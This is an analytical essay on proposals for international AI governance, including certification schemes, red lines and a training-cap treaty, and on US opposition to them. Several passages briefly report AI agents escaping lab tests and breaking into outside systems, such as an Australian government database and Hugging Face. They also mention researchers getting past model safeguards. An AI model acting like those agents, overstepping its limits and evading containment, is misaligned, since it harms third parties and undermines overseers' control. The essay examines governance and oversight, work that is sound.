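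This argument has broad support. Ed Miliband, Britain's foreign secretary, told the Council that his country would seek a single set of global standards when it leads the G20 in 2027. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* supports making safety practices interoperable across organisations and countries, so that evidence prepared for one regulator would be useful to another. The governments that agreed in Seoul in 2024 to work on shared risk thresholds also promised to develop interoperable safety tests, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*.

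Fifty systems would fairly clearly cost more than one, but it is less clear that they would catch fewer dangers, because teams that use different methods may notice different ones. A single official test would have one set of blind spots, and developers could learn to pass it without making their models safer. Governments could avoid some of these problems by agreeing on definitions and thresholds while leaving the testing to several independent teams.

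This argument offers the least support of the five for a new global body. ISO already writes technical standards, the network of safety institutes already compares testing methods, and governments can agree to recognise each other's tests. Rules can also converge without a central authority. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, argues that frontier safety legislation in California, New York and Illinois moves the country toward a common baseline and helps prepare for a global framework led by the United States.

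But OpenAI does not regard matching state laws as a substitute for a national law. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) says the company will support state legislation until Congress acts. If voluntary matching is only a stopgap among American states, which share a legal system and a federal government, it will probably be harder to achieve among countries.

A global standard-setter could also be too slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that within four years models went from struggling with a single line of code to doing most of the programming at the biggest AI companies. He compares political institutions to a tree that takes a day to say hello. He is writing about politics in general, but a body that needs the agreement of many governments would probably be slower than most, and its tests might be out of date by the time it adopted them.

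### Warnings about serious incidents

When an agent escapes from one laboratory, others may have the same weakness. The victims may be abroad and may not know they have been harmed. A warning can help both the other laboratories and the victims, but the later it comes, the less it helps. For this reason Bengio, Altman and the sponsors of the 2026 Call all want governments to hear quickly about serious incidents in other countries.

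Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. Without a common definition, one company might count an agent's escape from a test as an incident while another recorded it as a routine software fault. Altman asked for secure channels. These matter because a detailed account of how an agent broke into a system is useful both to people defending similar systems and to anyone who wants to attack them.

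Without such arrangements, a country can be slow to learn of an intrusion. Australia learned of the intrusion into its system only months afterwards, according to a headline from The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

This argument has come closest to persuading the United States and China. Shortly before the briefing, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that American and Chinese officials had discussed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. By 8 October, the Center on International Cooperation was describing a narrow deal between the two countries on AI incidents.

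A channel between Washington and Beijing would not have helped Australia, though. It would help other countries whose systems an American or Chinese agent enters only if one of the two governments chose to pass the news on. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that the signatories of the Paris Call pledged in November to share warnings about serious incidents, but they include only six states.

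Incident reporting is a good case for a global but modest organisation. It would need an agreed definition of an incident and a small staff who could receive a report at any hour and pass it to the right people in every member state. It would not need inspectors or the power to punish anyone. National laws would still have to make companies report incidents that embarrass them, which is the hardest part.

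### A say for countries without developers

Bengio complained to the Council that a small group of people in a handful of countries is making decisions that affect everyone. Countries without frontier developers are exposed to accidents and misuse like any other, but they have no such company to regulate, and few have a market large enough to influence a foreign one by threatening to ban its products. If people who bear a serious risk should have a say in whether others create it, these countries need a forum where they can have that say.

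Lewis Garseedah Brown II, Liberia's ambassador to the UN, told the Council in September that it could not wait for a total collapse before organising collective defences. He also warned against regulating AI too much or too little. At an earlier Council debate, Somalia and Sierra Leone said that the uneven spread of AI puts vulnerable nations at risk, according to the Stimson Center.

Altman also said that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. He wanted governments to shape those decisions through democratic processes and answer to the people they serve. The US government could claim to do that for Americans without consulting other countries, so his remark supports public control of AI more clearly than it supports international control.

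National rules, however well they match, cannot give people in other countries a say in how AI is regulated. If the United States and China adopted identical and excellent laws, Liberians would be safer but would have no more say than before. The same would be true of an agreement between the two countries.

The principle behind the argument is disputable, because countries routinely impose risks on one another, for example through their banks and power stations, and rarely give their neighbours a vote. Supporters can answer that AI is different because the possible harm is so large. That answer is more convincing the more seriously one takes the warnings of Guterres and Bengio.

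A right to be heard also does not determine what a body should do. Many governments have used their seats in the UN's Global Dialogue to ask for more access to AI. Yejin Choi, an AI researcher, told the UN Security Council in 2025 that "access must be the north star", according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. A body that gave every country an equal voice might put more effort into spreading AI than into restraining the most capable models.

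### Whether the companies gain from rules

It is reasonable to be suspicious when companies ask governments to regulate them. Licences, audits and tests cost roughly the same for a small developer as for a large one, so rich companies can afford them more easily, and they can keep new competitors out. Warnings are also a form of advertising, because a company that calls its product powerful enough to threaten humanity is telling investors that the product is very powerful. The Star reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei warned the Council of a risk to humanity as a whole, and said in the same speech that Anthropic believed it had the best record in the industry for preventing such risks.

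Altman anticipated part of this objection, saying that standards should not lock in the established companies and should support developers of both open and closed models. No one has written the standards yet, so that promise is untested. OpenAI wants the American rules to depend on a model's capabilities, which would spare most small developers. But a challenger would start to face the full cost of complying at about the time it became a serious rival to OpenAI.

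Bengio told the Council that he understood why people suspected a marketing stunt, but that many independent experts had validated the reports of dangerous behaviour. Some of the evidence also comes from sources other than OpenAI, namely organisations that the agents broke into, including the Australian government and Hugging Face, which published its own timeline of the July attack. Bengio has no frontier model to sell, though he leads an organisation that works on safer AI and could benefit from greater demand for it.

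The companies have also asked for some measures that could hurt them. If the US government could block a model, as Amodei proposes, it could block one of Anthropic's just before an important launch. Asking for such measures is some evidence of sincerity, but a company may accept that risk if it expects to pass the tests more easily than its competitors.

The companies' motives are therefore a good reason to be careful about who writes the rules, but not to dismiss the danger, which others have documented. Bengio made a similar point when he asked for "true scientific independence from the companies". If OpenAI and Anthropic supplied most of the experts who set the tests and thresholds, an international body could protect the two companies' position in every member country.

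## Proposed designs, from shared standards to binding limits

Supporters of an international AI body disagree about how much power it should have over countries and companies. Their designs differ on five points: who belongs, what members must do, what triggers those duties, who checks compliance, and what happens to a member that breaks the rules. The detailed proposals that researchers and companies began publishing in 2023 range from a panel of experts to a sanctions-backed ban on training large models.

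### Two proposals from 2023

One of the earliest proposals came from OpenAI, a company that the rules would have bound. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, suggested an international authority similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The proposal dealt with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

Once a project passed a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute, the authority could inspect the developer's systems, demand audits, test whether the developer met safety standards, and restrict how widely it deployed a model. Projects below the threshold would need no licence. The essay does not say which states would belong, or what would happen to a state that refused inspection.

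Altman and his colleagues expected the rules to be introduced in stages. Companies would adopt some of them voluntarily, and individual countries could then put them into practice before an international authority did. Developers might also agree to limit how much capability grew each year. The three men opposed trying to stop superintelligence altogether, because they thought the benefits were too great and that stopping it would take something like global surveillance, which might still fail.

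Two months later, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) divided the work among four possible institutions. The researchers, who included Yoshua Bengio, came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities. A commission of experts would assess the risks and benefits of advanced AI, much as the IPCC assesses climate science. A governance organisation would set standards, help countries apply them and perhaps check compliance. A partnership of governments and companies would give poorer countries access to advanced AI, and a research project would supply safety researchers with computing power and models.

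The UN's scientific panel now does the commission's job, with nearly the same instruction to inform policy without prescribing it. Ho and colleagues doubted that such a body could easily build a consensus, partly because it would have little research to draw on. A recent IPCC assessment, by comparison, drew on 14,000 papers. They also worried that the partnership for access could spread AI's dangers along with its benefits, since a model that helps chemists discover drugs may also help someone design a poison. Still, they thought access could be used to reward countries that accept the rules.

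The governance organisation comes closest to a regulator, but how close depends on how it checks compliance. The mildest version would let countries report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. A stronger one would review each country's laws and how well it enforces them, and the most intrusive would send inspectors to large data centres. Ho and colleagues expected more intrusive checks to make agreement harder.

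An international AI regulator could start with a small group of like-minded countries or with a broader membership. A small group can decide quickly, which matters when AI models change every few months. But countries that had no part in writing the rules may be reluctant to join later.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would agree minimum standards with national regulators and certify countries that meet them. The design relies on trade, because a state that refuses to join a safety agreement may still want to sell to the states that joined. Members would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop exporting specialised chips to those countries.

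The design borrows from aviation, where the United States can bar a country's airlines if that country's safety oversight falls short. It covers only civilian AI, not systems that a state builds for its armed forces or intelligence services, because Trager and colleagues expected military agreements to take longer.

Each country's own regulator would supervise AI developers, while the IAIO would check whether the country had adopted the standards in law and could enforce them. The IAIO would not normally inspect developers itself, because its inspectors could learn how a leading laboratory trains its models, and a rival state might obtain that information.

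Trager and colleagues outlined three licences that a country might have to require. The first covers the development and release of any model trained with more than a set amount of compute, for example 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP). The second covers companies that train models on a large scale, and the third covers data centres above a certain size, perhaps 1,000 advanced chips.

Suppose a hypothetical country, Ruritania, wants certification, and its leading developer, Zenda, plans to train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP. Ruritania first passes a licensing law and sets up a regulator. The IAIO examines the law and checks whether the regulator has the staff and authority to stop a company that ignores the law. If Ruritania has too few experts, it can ask the IAIO to monitor Zenda, but Ruritania must still punish any breach itself. Once satisfied, the IAIO certifies Ruritania.

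Zenda then applies for its company licence by showing that its systems are secure and that it has followed earlier rules. Before it trains the model, it tells the regulator which data, methods and chips it will use. Zenda or an outside evaluator assesses what harm the model could do. The data centre has its own licence, which bars it from selling computing power to unlicensed projects. The regulator checks that the training ran on the chips Zenda named, and sets conditions for release, such as protecting the model's parameters from theft.

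A few years later, a new government in Ruritania wants Zenda to catch up with foreign rivals and tells the regulator to approve Zenda's next model without an assessment. The IAIO discovers this and withdraws Ruritania's certificate, but it cannot fine Zenda or make it delete the model. The other members respond under their own laws by blocking products that rely on Ruritanian AI and halting exports of advanced chips to the country. Zenda loses foreign customers and its supply of new hardware, and so does every other AI developer in Ruritania, however careful. This gives them all a reason to press the government to restore proper checks.

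This threat would work best against a country like Ruritania, which needs foreign chips and customers. It would work much less well against the United States, because countries that refused American AI would lose access to many of the best models. Software is also harder to stop at a border than an aircraft or a ship, and Trager and colleagues accept that export controls would have to evolve to deal with it. Open-weight models are even harder to stop, since people can download a copy without buying anything.

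A stricter version would certify a country only if it had already written the trade restrictions into its own law. Countries often fail to punish a violation because each hopes another will bear the cost. Under this version, the punishment would start automatically, and a government would have to change its law to avoid taking part. But fewer countries might join at the start. If a country with a large market later left, others might follow, and the system could weaken or collapse.

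The IAIO would also struggle to update its standards without learning technical secrets. If a laboratory found a way to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the compute, the licensing threshold would be too high, but the laboratory's government might not want to explain why to an organisation that includes its rivals. Trager and colleagues suggest that the government could recommend a lower threshold without giving the technical reason, though they admit that other members would find this less convincing.

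Each member would enforce the rules through its own trade laws, so the design, though complex, needs no treaty that gives the IAIO power over states. Trager and colleagues thought governments could settle the structure within six months of a global summit. The Bletchley summit took place that November, but governments left it without such a plan.

### What the UN's advisers recommended in 2024

In 2023 António Guterres said he would react favourably to a new UN agency for AI and suggested the IAEA as a model, an idea closer to OpenAI's proposal. But the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, the expert group he then appointed, did not recommend an agency in its final report in 2024.

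Amandeep Singh Gill, Guterres's technology envoy and a member of the group, said at the launch that the world did not need an agency for now. He added that the group was "not saying that we would never need something like that", according to ABC News' *UN experts urge United Nations to lay foundations for global governance*.

The group's other recommendations suggest why it thought an agency could wait. The UN report *Governing AI for Humanity* identified gaps in representation, coordination and implementation. To fill them, it recommended the scientific panel and the policy dialogue that the General Assembly later created. It also proposed an exchange for AI standards, a network and a fund to help countries build capacity, a framework for data, and an AI office within the UN Secretariat. These measures would help governments understand AI, discuss it and benefit from it. An agency with inspectors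 would mainly address a different risk, that a developer might build something dangerous without telling anyone.

That problem looked less urgent when Gill spoke in 2024, almost two years before AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. The 2026 Call has since reopened the question the group put off.

### The call for red lines

Some campaigners want to settle what AI must never do before choosing an institution. On 22 September 2025, Maria Ressa announced the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at a UN meeting in New York. The call urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "clear and verifiable" limits for AI, with strong enforcement. The limits would apply to all providers of advanced AI.

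More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations supported the Global Call for AI Red Lines at its launch, according to the campaign's *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). They included ten Nobel laureates, nine former heads of state or ministers, and senior staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Maria Ressa and Yoshua Bengio, who both signed, now co-chair the UN's scientific panel on AI.

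A red line forbids a use or behaviour outright, unlike a capability threshold, which a model can cross and still be legal. The organisers cite international agreements on biological weapons and human cloning as precedents.

The appeal calls for extensive powers but does not list the red lines, name an organisation to enforce them or set a penalty. These omissions probably helped it attract such varied supporters, because they did not have to agree on which uses to ban. Governments would have to settle those questions before they could sign a treaty.

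The deadline is now less than a month away, and governments seem almost certain to miss it. The Paris Call of November 2026 set no shared limits on risk. In September, two of the three organisers, CeSIA and The Future Society, were still asking governments to open negotiations. They did so in *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), issued jointly with AI Safety Connect, which brings diplomats and AI safety researchers together.

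The statement is more specific than the 2025 appeal. Its main demand is that governments limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, until developers can do it safely. Each company now decides for itself how much recursive self-improvement is too much. Governments would use the companies' limits to set a common threshold, which outsiders would verify.

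An independent authority would enforce safety requirements, and developers would have to show that their most capable systems met them, including systems used only by their own staff. Covering internal use would help with accidents like the one at Hugging Face, for which the 2026 Call's pre-release tests would come too late. Auditors would decide what to test and could publish their findings. Governments would prepare ways to shut systems down in a crisis.

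AI Safety Connect asks governments to negotiate an international authority that can verify whether thresholds have been breached, but it leaves open whether a national or an international authority would punish breaches.

### A treaty that caps training

The most restrictive detailed design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would stop AI from becoming generally more capable, possibly for decades.

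They write that many experts put the chance that future AI will cause human extinction at around 10%, and that no government would accept such a risk from a nuclear plant. Because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, they would set the limit low and stop well before that point. A reader who thinks the risk is far smaller, or that researchers will learn to control such systems as they build them, has much less reason to accept the treaty.

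The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its first executive council. Other powerful states might join the council later, and every country could join the treaty. This would let the two countries whose agreement matters most act quickly, but it would give smaller countries little control over a treaty that restricted their own research.

Developers could freely train models using less than 10²² FLOP of compute. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would require approval and monitoring, and larger runs would be illegal.

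The upper limit matches the threshold at which Trager and colleagues suggested, two years earlier, that developers should need a licence. By 2025, models that anyone could download had passed it. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. The treaty would let people keep using existing models but ban training new ones on that scale.

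Limiting compute would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and a developer could then train it without telling anyone.

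Governments could keep lowering the thresholds, but eventually they would have to monitor home computers. The treaty would therefore also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or compliance harder to verify. Developers could still work on narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research but see no alternative.

Inspectors and intelligence agencies would track chips. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule could apply even to fairly small companies and university laboratories.

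A country that broke the rules or refused to join could face diplomatic pressure, sanctions and a ban on chip exports. If these failed, members could use other means to disrupt its AI projects. The main description of the treaty does not say how far they could go, and a state that believed it faced extinction might consider measures that its target would regard as acts of war.

The group accepts that people would also lose benefits from better AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could expose secrets, and governments could abuse the monitoring system. It concedes that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in 2025 to agree.

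Delay also causes a problem for the plan, which aims to halt progress before anyone builds AI that can do much of the work of AI research. Once such a model exists, governments would have to control how people run it as well as how developers train its successor, which would require more intrusive checks. Dario Amodei says that models already do most of the programming at the biggest AI companies. Programming is only part of AI research, but a treaty drafted in 2025 may need tighter controls by the time anyone negotiates it.

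### Where the 2026 Call falls

The 2026 Call goes further than the UN's advisers did in 2024 because it includes verification and capability thresholds. It is much less demanding than certification, under which a country that ignored the standards would lose trade.

| | Members | Main duties | Trigger | Checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2026 Call** | Open to UN members | None binding; the institution could set standards | Capability threshold | Institution would "enable" them | None |
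| **Certification (2023)** | States that meet the standards | License developers, large models and data centres | Compute, for example 10²⁴ FLOP | National regulators check companies; the IAIO checks countries | Loss of trade in AI products and chips |
| **OpenAI's authority (2023)** | Not specified | Accept audits, safety standards and limits on deployment | Capability or compute | International inspectors | Not specified |
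| **Red lines (2025)** | All governments | Ban certain uses and behaviours | Crossing a red line | Not specified | "Robust enforcement", not defined |
| **Training cap (2025)** | Coalition led by the United States and China | Stop large training runs and some research | 10²² FLOP for approval, 10²⁴ for a ban | Inspectors and intelligence agencies | Sanctions, then other measures |

The choice of trigger affects when a regulator can act. A compute threshold lets a regulator stop a large project before the model exists, but compute is only a rough guide to danger and becomes a worse one as algorithms improve. A capability threshold measures danger more directly, but by the time governments met under the 2026 Call, the developer would already have the model that worried them.

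### Whether the Call is too weak

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that wants to stop the race to superintelligence, welcomed the 2026 Call but asked for much more. In *We must pressure AI companies*, FLI's policy director, Brakel (2026), described the proposed institution as one of several "excellent first steps", along with a proposal by Amodei and Altman to have on-site inspectors test their companies' systems. Brakel wanted oversight to be independent and binding, and warned governments not to protect the companies from lawsuits in return for their cooperation.

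Brakel argued that the most dangerous work should not continue while governments consider creating an institution. He wanted governments to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, as Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, had urged. He also wanted them to invest in technology for verifying how chips are used, which a later agreement between the United States and China would need.

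FLI's president, Aguirre (2026), had already listed measures he thought every country should take at once in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*. He called for companies to need a licence before developing or releasing a system, for executives to be criminally liable if their systems cause significant harm, and for a halt to the most dangerous capabilities. He also wanted countries to shut out companies that could not meet basic safety requirements.

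A government could adopt most of these measures without an international body, so the list is partly an argument against waiting for one. But most countries have no frontier developer to license, and a small country that banned a leading model might hurt its own businesses more than the developer. A ban would put more pressure on the developer if many countries imposed it together under the same standard, and an international institution could help them agree on that standard.

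Supporters of a gradual approach can reply that a weak institution may grow. Even Scher and colleagues, whose proposed treaty is far stricter than anything in the Call, would build up to it in stages, starting with transparency and trust-building measures. They argue that arms control agreements have usually developed this way. Trager and colleagues likewise suggest that a small group of countries could start certification and admit others later.

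The institution proposed in the Call could gain influence without new powers. If it published a good standard for testing frontier models, several large markets could pass laws admitting AI products only from countries that enforced it. The standard would remain formally voluntary, but developers in countries that didn't enforce it would be unable to sell their AI products in those markets.

This growth is not guaranteed, as the slow ratification of the Council of Europe's AI treaty shows. A weak institution might also reduce pressure for a stronger one, because governments could cite it as proof that they were acting. Scher and colleagues warn that delay lets chips spread to more places, which would make a later agreement harder to verify.

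The disagreement is therefore mostly about speed. FLI signed AI Safety Connect's September statement, which urges more governments to join the Call and all governments to start negotiating thresholds and a verifying authority now. According to the statement, more than 27 heads of state and government backed the Call by 24 September, up from 22 names at the launch.

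## Why the US government says no

Until January 2025, the US government helped write international principles for AI. It has since rejected global governance of AI, most clearly in two speeches to the UN Security Council by Michael Kratsios, President Donald Trump's science adviser.

### From sponsor to opponent

In March 2024, under President Joe Biden, the United States proposed the first UN General Assembly resolution devoted to AI. About 120 countries co-sponsored the resolution, which dealt with safe and trustworthy AI systems, and all 193 member states accepted it.

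That December the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, chaired a Security Council meeting on AI. According to a United Nations transcript, he listed safety promises from American companies, a G7 code of conduct for developers, guidelines on military AI that nearly 60 governments had joined, the Council of Europe's treaty and the new network of safety institutes. He said the United States had a responsibility to influence how AI evolved because it was home to the leading companies. He wanted the Council to help "set, update and eventually enforce international norms on AI". James Kariuki thanked the United States on Britain's behalf for its leadership in AI governance in *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*.

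Enforcement by the Security Council would go further than anything in the 2026 Call. But Blinken did not say how it would work, nearly everything on his list was voluntary, and his government had only a month left in office.

Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He still wanted international rules, provided that they fostered AI rather than strangled it. Kratsios was less accommodating that September, telling the Security Council, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control," according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025).

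In that sentence, Kratsios rejected only control by international bodies. In the same speech he praised "the prudence and cooperation of statesmen". Two governments can compare test results or warn each other about accidents without giving anyone authority over either government.

Some supporters took Kratsios's message to be blunter than it was. In *Kratsios On AI*, a note for the Lexington Institute, an American think tank, Steidler took Kratsios to mean that the UN would never dictate AI policy to the United States and that the country would lead the world in AI "in perpetuity". Kratsios had promised only that his country would stand at the forefront.

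By the time Kratsios returned to the Council in September 2026, AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for safeguards. His answer had hardly changed. The Center on International Cooperation reports that he said international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". According to *Heads of artificial intelligence firms tell UN Security Council*, an Associated Press report published by KSL, he added that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or constrain it with a new governance structure.

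Concern about "drift" helps explain why the United States would object to a text as mild as the 2026 Call. The proposed institution could not order a developer to do anything, but some of its supporters hope it will gain influence over time, and Kratsios seems to expect that too. If he is right, it makes sense for the United States to refuse before the institution exists.

American diplomats have kept to this position. They voted against the membership of the UN's scientific panel in February 2026, yet a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, took part in the Global Dialogue in July. She spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and protecting liberty, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

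### Innovation, and who would pay for caution

Officials most often argue that rules would slow innovation. If AI speeds up medical research and makes workers more productive, every month of delay also harms people, though nobody can identify them. Early rules may also address the wrong dangers and be hard to repeal. Kratsios said in 2025 that broad over-regulation "stifles innovation", and he called "so-called existential risk" one of several ideological fixations that endanger progress.

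This was easier to argue before the break-ins of 2026, whose victims included an allied government, although the break-ins don't prove that AI threatens human survival. Kratsios's objection to a new structure applies to the 2026 Call, but his objection to a pause does not, because the Call doesn't ask for one.

A rule that applied only above a compute or capability threshold would restrict American companies far more than anyone else. Tanner and colleagues cite the UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. Most of the governments voting for such a rule would have no developers for it to restrict, so they would give up little by being cautious.

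American officials tend to express their objection as a grievance about who built the technology. In Paris, Vance complained of foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies and said the United States would not accept it. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) quotes Christopher Landau, the deputy secretary of state, making the point more proudly in June 2026: "governments didn't build the frontier of technology here. Our companies did."

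American companies would bear most of the burden of regulation, but that is not obviously unfair. They build most of the models that could do damage, and people in other countries are exposed to that damage without owning the companies. The heavier burden would not necessarily shrink the American lead, since a rule that also bound Chinese developers would slow developers in both countries.

### Slow institutions and rival governments

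Kratsios told the Council in 2025 that "bureaucratic management" was not the way to a flourishing future. He did not dwell on the UN's slowness, but the Stimson Center observed after the same meeting that the UN designed many of its procedures in an era of telegrams and now applies them to problems that emerge "at the speed of algorithms".

The timeline of the UN's scientific panel supports this criticism. Its first comprehensive report will come about three years after the decision to create the panel, even though the panel only reviews research. A body with inspectors would need a treaty and would probably take much longer. However, the panel published its brief on the Hugging Face break-in about two months after the event, so an institution can work fairly quickly once it exists.

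Officials also suspect that rivals would use an international body for their own purposes. Landau said in June 2026 that "we must dispel the myth of AI global governance" developing in the UN and in the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China is setting up. His grouping of the two suggests he thinks American influence would be weak in both.

A government suspicious of international regulation can make a strong case against it. A rival with many allies in the UN General Assembly could shape the standards, and inspectors could take technical secrets home. American companies would find it hard to hide a breach from courts, shareholders and journalists, while a laboratory under an authoritarian government might cheat undetected, leaving the United States to keep the agreement alone. This last objection depends on how well outsiders can check compliance, so good verification would largely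 answer it.

Other governments share Washington's fear of capture. At the September 2025 meeting, Russia's representative objected to the Security Council dealing with AI partly because Western states were overrepresented there. Voting rules matter a great deal when rival powers each expect the other side to dominate, and founding members usually write those rules. The United States already has a veto over the Security Council's enforcement powers and could demand similar protection in a new organisation. If it stays out, it avoids being bound but leaves other countries to design the organisation.

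### Liberty and sovereignty

The objection from liberty is more about who should hold power than about cost. Kratsios said in 2025 that over-regulation encourages centralisation and increases the danger that governments will use AI for "tyranny and conquest". He put his trust in free citizens and "the independence and sovereignty of nations".

An authority that can decide which models people may build or use has some power over what people can ask and learn. Its members would include governments that censor the internet. Americans could not vote out an international official who regulates AI badly, as they can a president. Kratsios warned that misuse of AI could "reinforce systems of political control and social engineering", and he thinks concentrating authority makes such misuse more likely.

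António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, also fears concentrated power. The day before Kratsios's 2026 speech, he warned of power passing from governments to "a handful of private corporations and individuals" (Hendrix, 2026, *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI*). Kratsios's argument doesn't adequately address this concern, because keeping the UN away from AI prevents one kind of centralisation but does nothing about the power of a few companies.

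Sovereignty is also an awkward principle for the United States to rely on alone when it refuses foreign inspectors. After the OpenAI agent's intrusion into a government database, Australia can cite the same principle, with equal justification, for wanting some assurance about what American laboratories are doing.

### Relying on national law

If the United States governed its own developers well, a global regulator would add little for most of today's frontier models. US agencies have jurisdiction over the laboratories, US courts can hear complaints, and US officials can use classified information that they would never show to an international body. Kratsios told the Council in 2025 that AI used for national security would meet the standards "found in the laws of the United States", and that the country held its companies to high commercial standards.

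The federal rules for frontier models are thin, however. Tanner and colleagues describe Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Officials use a classified process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before release. Trump expressly ruled out mandatory licences or permits. He also told the Treasury to set up a voluntary clearinghouse where companies and operators of critical infrastructure can coordinate on finding and fixing software flaws.

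The order's only stated purpose for the 30 days is to work out whether a model is covered. It puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge and gives NIST, the government's standards institute, only an advisory role. Yet a centre within NIST has the agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. Tanner and colleagues could not tell whether the new access would feed into that testing or run alongside it.

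Someone who accepts that national governments should regulate AI could still conclude that the US government has not done so. Trump seems content with that. Gold (2026) reports in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that he called in September 2026 for leaving AI "exactly where it is". Gold thinks the White House and its allies are isolated in wanting AI to accelerate without government ground rules, and notes that even China's leader, Xi Jinping, takes a different view.

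### What Washington offers instead

The Trump administration does want other countries to cooperate on AI, under American leadership and mostly through trade. International diplomacy is one of three parts of its July 2025 AI Action Plan, along with faster innovation and more infrastructure.

Its main partnership is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of semiconductors, AI technology and rare earths. The founding declaration is not binding. Ten more partners joined at a second summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, bringing the total to 24. They were the EU, three of its member states (Germany, Greece and the Netherlands), Kazakhstan and five Latin American countries, including Argentina and Panama. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement.

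On 1 July the State Department invited bids for three projects worth between $1 million and $50 million each. The funds originally came from a law to support the chip industry. The department wants a digital platform that certifies where chips, AI equipment and critical minerals come from, so that trusted shipments can clear customs faster. It plans to try the system in Panama's ports first.

At the June summit, Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, also unveiled the Declaration on AI Opportunity. He said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". Landau said more than 20 countries supported the initiative. Tanner and colleagues count 35 signatories, including the United States, for what appears to be the same text under a slightly different name.

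Helberg offered "innovation sovereignty" as an alternative to digital sovereignty, which is the idea that a country should build and control every layer of its own technology. Helberg says a country has innovation sovereignty if its researchers and companies can contribute to the next breakthrough, even when they rely on partners for chips or models. This definition lets small countries think of themselves as sovereign, though they could never build the whole supply chain. It also suits the United States, because most of these countries would rely on American companies.

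The last part of the US offer is technology exports. Kratsios told the Council in 2025 that the United States would sell "full stack" packages, which combine the hardware, models and applications a country needs, so that allies could build their own AI systems with American technology. A year later he said that Washington wanted its allies and partners to share in the benefits of AI.

A government that mainly wants access to AI may find the American offer more attractive than anything in the 2026 Call. When the organisers of the UN's Global Dialogue asked participants for their priorities, governments were the only group to rank building capacity first. Most other groups chose safety. The American offer addresses the governments' priority fairly directly, but it creates no duty to test models and no common system for warning victims when an AI agent escapes.

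Many countries see no need to choose between American chips and common safeguards on the AI that runs on them. Australia, Germany, Kazakhstan and the Netherlands belong to Pax Silica and also signed the 2026 Call, as did the European Commission.

Washington may be less tolerant of countries joining a Chinese-led organisation. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (2026), the State Department prepared a letter in August telling the signatories of the AI Opportunity text to choose between the American coalition and Beijing's framework. The site is minor, and the department had not yet sent the letter at the time of the report. If the account is right, the offer has a condition, and a country that accepts it has less freedom than the word "sovereignty" suggests.

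### The June 2026 shutdown

On 25 June, when Helberg spoke against restriction, two of the most capable American models were offline because of an order from his own government.

Rasser (2026) reconstructs the events in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. Security researchers at Amazon reportedly found a way to get past the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. About a day later, on Friday 12 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that it now needed a licence to provide either model to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company concluded that it could comply only by switching the models off for everyone, Americans included. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June, after 18 days.

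Anthropic said that Lutnick's letter "did not provide specific details of its national security concern". Nobody outside the small group involved knows whether independent experts checked Amazon's findings.

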